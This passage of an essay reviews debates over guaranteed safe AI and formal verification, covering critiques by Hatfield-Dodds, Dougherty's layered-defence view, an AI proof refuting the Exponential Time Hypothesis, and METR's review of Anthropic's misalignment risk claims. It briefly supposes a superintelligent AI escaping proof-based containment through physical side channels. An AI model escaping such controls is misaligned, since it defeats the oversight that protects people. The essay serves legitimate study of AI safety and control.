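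Her reply didn't persuade Hatfield-Dodds. He complained that when asked whether the approach was feasible, advocates described it as suited to narrow, well-understood problems, but when explaining why it was important, they described it as necessary for near-future AI in general. He also found it odd to plan for monitors and backups if the guarantee was real. "It's vaporware," he wrote, adding that he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding many projects that should test the approach.

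Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about the two descriptions seems right. Ammann wrote that guaranteed safe AI was not a panacea and wasn't meant for AI capable of discovering new physics, but the paper's abstract argues that the approach is necessary. Hatfield-Dodds's point about monitors is weaker, because a guarantee that depends on stated assumptions is more useful if someone checks them, just as an airliner with a certified engine still carries instruments to detect faults.

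### One layer among several

By 2025 some supporters preferred to describe formal verification as one layer of protection. Quinn Dougherty, who edited a newsletter about progress in guaranteed safe AI, was still seeking supporters for the idea in March. In *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, Dougherty (2025) told a mailing list on the subject that an article about AI tools for reducing existential risk needed only "a little nudging" to fully support guaranteed safe AI.

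In October, Dougherty's *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* described formal verification as one layer of defence, like a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that other slices may cover, because a proof can't correct a specification that is wrong about the world. Dougherty complained that earlier position papers had caused problems by taking the opposite view. Omohundro had told him by email that he would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world than fully embrace layered defence.

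Dougherty had also given up on proofs about neural networks themselves. Goldhaber had hoped in 2024 that work by Jason Gross and colleagues might lead to such proofs. Dougherty now regarded that work as close to a negative result, because the resources the proofs required grew too fast even for toy networks. He wanted to use verification to protect important infrastructure, and to contain AI by accepting its code only if it came with a proof that it met a specification. He didn't expect this to contain an arbitrarily intelligent AI, which might escape through physical side channels. But he was betting that AI would become superhuman at writing proofs before it became that dangerous.

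He renamed the newsletter to match. The year-end edition, *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), announced a more explicit focus on AI security and a grant for communications and strategy. ARIA's programme moved towards cybersecurity around the same time. These changes fit Dickson's prediction that the useful results would look like existing code verification, although Ammann had also emphasised cybersecurity in her reply to him.

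Academic criticism has concentrated on whether anyone can specify safe behaviour at all. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits are fundamental and reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. This is an obstacle to a general-purpose verifier, but less of one to engineers who design a system to be easy to verify. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems are also quick to check, and guaranteed safe AI relies on this kind of difference between finding a solution and checking it.

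Official documents are weaker evidence of how outsiders saw the proposal, because the proposal's authors helped write them. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, and he, Russell and Tegmark contributed to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities and treats verification as one part of building trustworthy AI, along with specification and design. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Sam Ramadori of Bengio's organisation LawZero among its participants, along with people from Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance.

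### The predictions about theorem proving

AI has exceeded Omohundro's forecast about mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a logic problem called 3-SAT is to solve. This is far beyond what most people with a PhD could do. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reported that Lean had checked the system's proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

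It also gives a reason to doubt part of Dickson's fourth argument. He expected AI at the level of human experts to add little where experts had already spent decades. Yet AI overturned the hypothesis after about 25 years, before there was agreement that superintelligence had arrived. More intellectual labour can evidently matter a great deal, at least where a computer can check the result.

That last condition is the problem for the world model. Anyone can state 3-SAT exactly without measuring anything. The task is to determine whether a set of true-or-false choices can satisfy every constraint on a list, where any one of three choices is enough to satisfy each constraint. But a model of a virus or an electricity market can be consistent and still be false, and a proof checker can't detect that. An AI might speed up the search for better models, but someone would still have to compare them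 with experiments. The refutation is therefore strong evidence that a verifier can get the proofs it needs, but it provides very little evidence about whether the world model behind those proofs will be accurate.

Supporters of formal methods increasingly accept this division of labour. Willison (2025) highlighted a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream programming, because AI-written code needs more checking and AI makes the difficult verification languages easier to use. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents Lean as a way for people to oversee AI that produces more reasoning than they can read, while they still decide "whether the question is the right question".

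### Can tests rule out misalignment?

The position paper's other disputed claim was that testing can't provide adequate assurance about very capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds had wanted developers to extend current methods, using experiments as well as proofs. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

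This supports what Dalrymple and colleagues wrote about the weakness of existing evidence. It is also worrying, since limited capabilities will protect people only until the models improve. But METR was reviewing general-purpose models, whose work includes open-ended tasks for which Ammann thought nobody could write a formal specification. A verifier therefore couldn't simply replace better tests.
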